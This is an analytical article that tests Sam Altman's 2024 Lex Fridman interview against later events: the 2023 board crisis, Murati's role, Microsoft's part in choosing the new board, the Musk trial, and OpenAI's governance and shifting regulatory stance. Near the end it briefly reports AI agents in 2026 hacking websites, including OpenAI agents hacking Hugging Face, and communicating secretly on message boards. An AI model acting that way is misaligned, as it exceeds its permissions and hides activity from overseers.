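The texts include details that Altman left out of the interview. He offered to "just walk away" if it would help, and he worried that the directors might sue him. Murati wrote that they had walked her through "all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive, so by Sunday the board was giving at least one executive a fuller explanation than Altman says he received on Friday. Altman also asked her whether it was time to send the employees' letter to the board. He therefore knew about the letter beforehand and had a say in its timing, though this doesn't show that he organized it or pressed anyone to sign it. Murati thought it "wouldn't matter", because the directors didn't care if everyone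 quit.

The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026) reported that at the trial, Altman described that weekend as a "fog of war" in which he feared that everything he had built would be destroyed. He complained of having to "clean up a mess I didn't make". His tone was harsher than in 2024, when he told Fridman that his dominant emotion had been love, but he gave the same sequence of events.

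### Murati on both sides

Altman tells Fridman that Murati "did a great job during that weekend in a lot of chaos" (17:15). He doesn't mention that she had supplied much of the material against him.

Murati's complaints went back at least to September 2022, when she wrote a document criticizing the "constant panic" around OpenAI's projects and Altman's habit of raising concerns about her work with other people. She apparently gave it to him. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". She testified that she wanted Altman to stay, and both accounts could be true, since she could have discussed his removal without supporting it. But when the directors told her on the evening of 16 November that they had decided to fire him, she accepted the interim post and, by Hao's account, said she was confident she could explain the change to Microsoft and the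 other executives.

Within two days she was trying to undo it. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that by Sunday she was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman. She told Altman that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. She also told Nadella that she wouldn't put her name to a statement defending the board's decision, and that she hoped he could "help undo this". Her signature was first on the employees' letter.

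Toner testified scathingly that Murati had wanted the board to "legitimize" the firing without seeing that her own support would have done much to legitimize it. Toner said Murati had been watching which way the wind blew without realizing that "she was the wind". She also complained that Murati had no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to their decision.

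Murati defended herself at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. According to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, she said that once she realized the decision could be catastrophic for the company, she felt she had to act quickly, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't. Her claim is plausible because nearly all the staff were threatening to leave, although some might have stayed. Her two positions are also compatible, since she could think Altman a bad manager and still think that firing him so abruptly would wreck the company. Toner's complaint about her silence is harder to answer, because the staff were choosing a side without knowing where some of the board's evidence had come from.

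### How the two sides chose a new board

Early on Monday, Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to getting the board to resign. When he asked whether it was "for real this time", she pointed out that Sutskever had signed the letter. The show notes for Brockman's interview also say that Sutskever's public reversal "changed everything". D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still held three of the board's four votes, but they had lost the support of the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI, who had also pressed hardest for the dismissal.

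The main obstacle was who would replace the old board. Altman tells Fridman that to return, he "needed new board members", though he was grateful that D'Angelo stayed (8:43). In court he said more bluntly that he would go back only if the old board left and a new one took over that was "stable" and "would work with me". Requiring the board to work with him is odd for a chief executive, since the board is supposed to supervise him. D'Angelo's staying was a partial concession on that requirement.

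Altman says the executives and the old directors were looking for people both sides could accept. The old directors suggested Larry Summers, and Altman thinks he had proposed Bret Taylor before that weekend. He says there was no time for a rigorous process because "you do that on the battlefield" (9:57).

Altman doesn't mention Microsoft, but on Tuesday 21 November he was discussing board candidates in a group text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The group considered 14 people, whose names GeekWire reported when they became public at the trial. Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no", and Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had long sat on Amazon's board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had opposed both because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI.

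That evening Altman proposed the three-person board that OpenAI announced a few hours later, without a seat for himself. Smith called Summers "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept him, adding "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the others could live with it. He clearly hadn't wanted Summers either, which supports what he later told Fridman about where the suggestion came from. Nadella asked if he could phone Summers that night.

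Musk's lawyers argued that the texts showed how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit in which it had no formal say. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The outcome partly supports both arguments. Neither Greene nor Gordon joined, but Summers did, over Smith's objection. Nadella had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024. When Altman told Fridman that month how OpenAI was choosing its new directors, he talked about expertise in nonprofits, business, law and governance, but didn't mention Microsoft's part in proposing and rejecting candidates.

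## Does the later record bear out what Altman said about Musk and about control of AGI?

Altman's most specific claims about Musk are about his departure from OpenAI. When Fridman suggests that the people at OpenAI chose to part ways with Musk, Altman corrects him, saying "Elon chose to part ways" (27:34). He says Musk thought OpenAI was going to fail and wanted total control to turn it around. According to Altman, Musk wanted at various times to make OpenAI a for-profit company that he controlled or to merge it with Tesla, and he left after the others refused.

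Altman is vaguer about why Musk sued. "I don't know what it's really about", he says at 24:52, though he doubts that Musk's stated concern for open-source software is the real reason. In notes published the following week, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, said this was the right thing to say in public but was sure that Altman had strong suspicions. At trial in 2026, OpenAI argued that Musk had sued because he couldn't control the company and wanted to help xAI, the competitor he launched in 2023, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

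### The 2017 dispute over control

Altman described the dispute in more detail under oath. In 2017 OpenAI's software beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, and the founders concluded that they needed far more money for computing power. In August and September they discussed setting up a for-profit arm. Altman testified that Musk didn't object to one but wanted most of the equity and control of the company. SiliconANGLE reported that Musk first asked for 90%, arguing that he was the best known of the founders. Musk said his control would be temporary. Altman didn't believe him, and was uncomfortable when Musk said he might leave the company to his children.

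The talks ended without agreement. Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million, which left OpenAI very short of money, and resigned from the board in February 2018. Altman also testified that Musk had pushed for a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

All this matches the interview, but much of it is Altman repeating his own account, this time as a defendant. His claim that Musk had lost faith has better support, because the court saw an email in which Musk wrote that OpenAI would never be a "serious counterweight" to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Musk says he was responding to deceptive conduct, the same conduct he thinks the board noticed in 2023.

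Altman left his own ambitions out of the story he told Fridman. He and Musk had both wanted to be chief executive, and Musk's lawyer Molo told the court that Altman was "fixated" on the job during the 2017 talks. Molo produced a message in which Brockman and Sutskever told Altman they hadn't been able to trust his judgment during the negotiations. They also asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and wanted to know how it affected his political goals. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman explained he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

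The message shows that two of the other founders had doubts about Altman as well, six years before Sutskever pressed the board to fire him. It doesn't show that Musk asked for less than Altman says he did.

### The lawsuit and the verdict

The suit that Altman and Fridman discussed never came to trial. Musk had filed it in a California state court, and he withdrew it in June 2024. In August he filed a new suit in federal court, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. Fridman had said that he didn't think the first suit was legally serious, and Mowshowitz had agreed. The second suit was serious enough to reach a jury, although a Fortune colleague quoted in Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) said that most legal analysts still thought it weak.

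Musk wanted the court to remove Altman, undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and award OpenAI's charitable arm well over $100 billion in damages. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

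The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026), so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose or on whose account of 2017 was right.

The time limit went to trial because the two sides disagreed about when Musk had learned of OpenAI's plans. Gerrit De Vynck, a Washington Post reporter, recalled on PBS NewsHour that Musk said he had read only the first page of certain documents OpenAI sent him. The jury evidently thought he knew enough, or should have, more than three years before he sued. That gives some indirect support to Altman's testimony that he had kept Musk informed. De Vynck expected OpenAI to tell investors that a judge had "signed off on our situation", but the judgment doesn't go nearly that far.

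Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit and said the decision set a precedent for looting charities, the Washington Examiner reported. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. As far as public reports show, the appeals court had not ruled by early December 2026.

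### Was the failed firing a check on power?

Near the end of the interview, Fridman says that whoever builds AGI first will get a lot of power, and asks whether Altman trusts himself with it. Altman says that neither he nor anyone else should have total control over OpenAI or over AGI (1:38:14), but he doesn't answer yes or no. He then brings up the best evidence against himself, which is that the board could legally fire him but "in practice, it didn't quite work". He calls this "its own kind of governance failure". He thinks he can defend everything he did that weekend, but admits that it is now harder to look Fridman in the eye and say that the board can just fire him.

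Earlier, at 3:08, Altman had said that the road to AGI "should be a giant power struggle", then immediately corrected himself: "Well, not should. I expect that to be the case." The clip that opens the podcast leaves out the correction, so anyone who heard only the opening could think he wanted a power struggle.

Fridman interprets the failed firing generously, saying that people still had power, so the board couldn't be too powerful either. Altman agrees that a balance of power is good. There is a fair case for this view. It is useful for somebody to be able to stop four people who answer to nobody if they make a serious mistake, and the directors had acted hastily, with few people at OpenAI supporting them.

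Altman tells Fridman that at times he thought the crisis might be one of the worst things ever to happen for AI safety. Mowshowitz asked why, if Altman believed that, he didn't tell everyone to support Murati or Emmett Shear while OpenAI looked for a permanent chief executive. Mowshowitz concluded that Altman had been willing to put safety at risk to keep power. Altman's offer to Murati to walk away and his refusal to return without a new board both complicate that conclusion.

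Both interpretations fit the facts, but they have different implications for the future. The employees and Microsoft were no more accountable to the public than the directors were, and they used their power to get Altman reinstated. If they would never use it against him, they are a check only on the board. Still, this is a single case, and the directors handled it badly. A board that set out its evidence and prepared staff and investors might have succeeded in removing him.

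### Who can remove Altman now?

The nonprofit's directors still control the business, at least on paper. Since the restructuring of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the board of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace its members at any time. OpenAI lists Altman and seven independent members as the Foundation's directors. When the new structure took effect, all of them also sat on the Group's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee and attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. A second director was to give up their Group seat within a year.

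At the trial Molo pointed out that Altman was chief executive of both the Foundation and the business, and asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question for a while, then said, "I have no present intent of doing so." The question was slightly unfair, because the independent directors greatly outnumber Altman and could dismiss him without his vote. But Molo had found a real weakness, because the Foundation is supposed to supervise the business and nearly the same people, Altman included, sit on both boards.

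The restructuring also brought in outside supervision. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. Kolter's committee can block a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. OpenAI must also give the state 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to any change that would end its sole right to appoint the Group's directors. These conditions are a modest step toward what Altman told Fridman he would like, a board that would "answer to the world as a whole" (7:03).

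The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit arguably tried to when its board fired Altman in November 2023, but that attempt collapsed within five days, so it hardly helps OpenAI's case.

Altman also told Fridman that he had never had or wanted "super-voting control" over OpenAI, meaning shares with enough extra votes to outvote everyone else. Nothing in the later record contradicts him. OpenAI has a special class of stock, Class N, but the Foundation holds it. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) noted in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake in the business and still control the board. They belong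 to a coalition that campaigns for tighter oversight of OpenAI, and they see this arrangement as a risk investors should know about.

Other shareholders could still have some say over directors. OpenAI needs the Foundation's consent to create most kinds of new stock that can vote on directors, with an exception for Class B shares, such as those issued to make an acquisition. Both the California agreement and the conditions published by Delaware News (2025) give the Foundation "sole" power to appoint directors, but neither uses that word about removing them.

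Listing OpenAI on the stock market could change the arrangement. When SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, went public, it gave him shares with ten votes each, so nobody can remove him without his consent, according to Open MIC's *Investor Brief*. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a listing in June 2026 without deciding when to go ahead. OpenAI hasn't published the terms, so it isn't yet clear whether Altman will receive shares with extra votes.

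Altman may not need super-voting shares. He had none in 2023, and the board still couldn't keep him out. De Vynck said after the trial that OpenAI's big investors and current directors all support Altman, in part because they are making a lot of money. Altman's statement about voting control is true as far as anyone can tell, but it doesn't address the problem he had just described to Fridman.

### Government rules and loss of control

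In the same answer, Altman says that no company should make decisions about AGI and that governments need to "put rules of the road in place". He expects critics such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to accuse him of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect OpenAI from competitors. He says the charge is untrue and that it will become clear over time why rules matter.

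Altman's position on regulation has since shifted more than once. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported that in 2023 he urged the Senate to create a regulatory agency that could block dangerous models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that he said he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

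Altman never told Fridman which rules he wanted, so the 2025 testimony doesn't strictly contradict the interview. But it fits poorly with his view that companies shouldn't be making these decisions, because without outside approval a company decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release. Politics probably explains some of the change. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, also on Mowshowitz's blog, guesses that Altman was representing his business and going along with Washington's turn against regulation.

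By 2026 Altman was calling for stronger measures again. In April he published principles for OpenAI that included a promise to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" (Shubham, 2026, *AI should not concentrate power in a few hands,” says Sam Altman*). In June he and Jakub Pachocki called for an international body that could coordinate the development of the most advanced AI and slow it down where necessary (Wealth Professional, *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent*). That call is hard to reconcile with his plea a year earlier for regulation that wouldn't slow OpenAI down.

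Altman's remarks on losing control of AI have held up less well. At 1:41:45 he tells Fridman that this is not his top worry, though it has been at times and may be again. When Fridman raises the idea of an AI escaping onto the internet, Altman calls it a "theatrical risk". He says a big group of well-meaning safety researchers got "super-hung up" on this one problem without making much progress, and that it crowded out discussion of other serious risks. He adds that OpenAI does need to work on it. Mowshowitz, who liked most of the interview, found this passage "strategically hostile" and thought the word "theatrical" was a way to dismiss the danger.

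In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked websites and secretly communicated with one another on message boards. The agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were OpenAI's own. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that in September Altman said everyone should agree not to take actions that "would risk losing control of the future to AI". The scenario he had called theatrical was no longer far-fetched, but he wasn't contradicting himself, since he had allowed in 2024 that his priorities might change.

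He had also changed his view of OpenAI's structure. In 2024 he said that if the founders had known what was coming, they would have started an ordinary company (33:09). *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) gives a fuller account of the September interview, in which he said OpenAI had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" for moments like this one, when it needed to make decisions that weren't obviously good for shareholders. His example was putting off the stock market listing until after 2026 to concentrate on safety. Safety may have been a sincere reason for waiting, but it wasn't the only one. OpenAI had been leaning towards a delay since June, when a major consideration was the listing of SpaceX, whose shares rose afterwards and then quickly tumbled.
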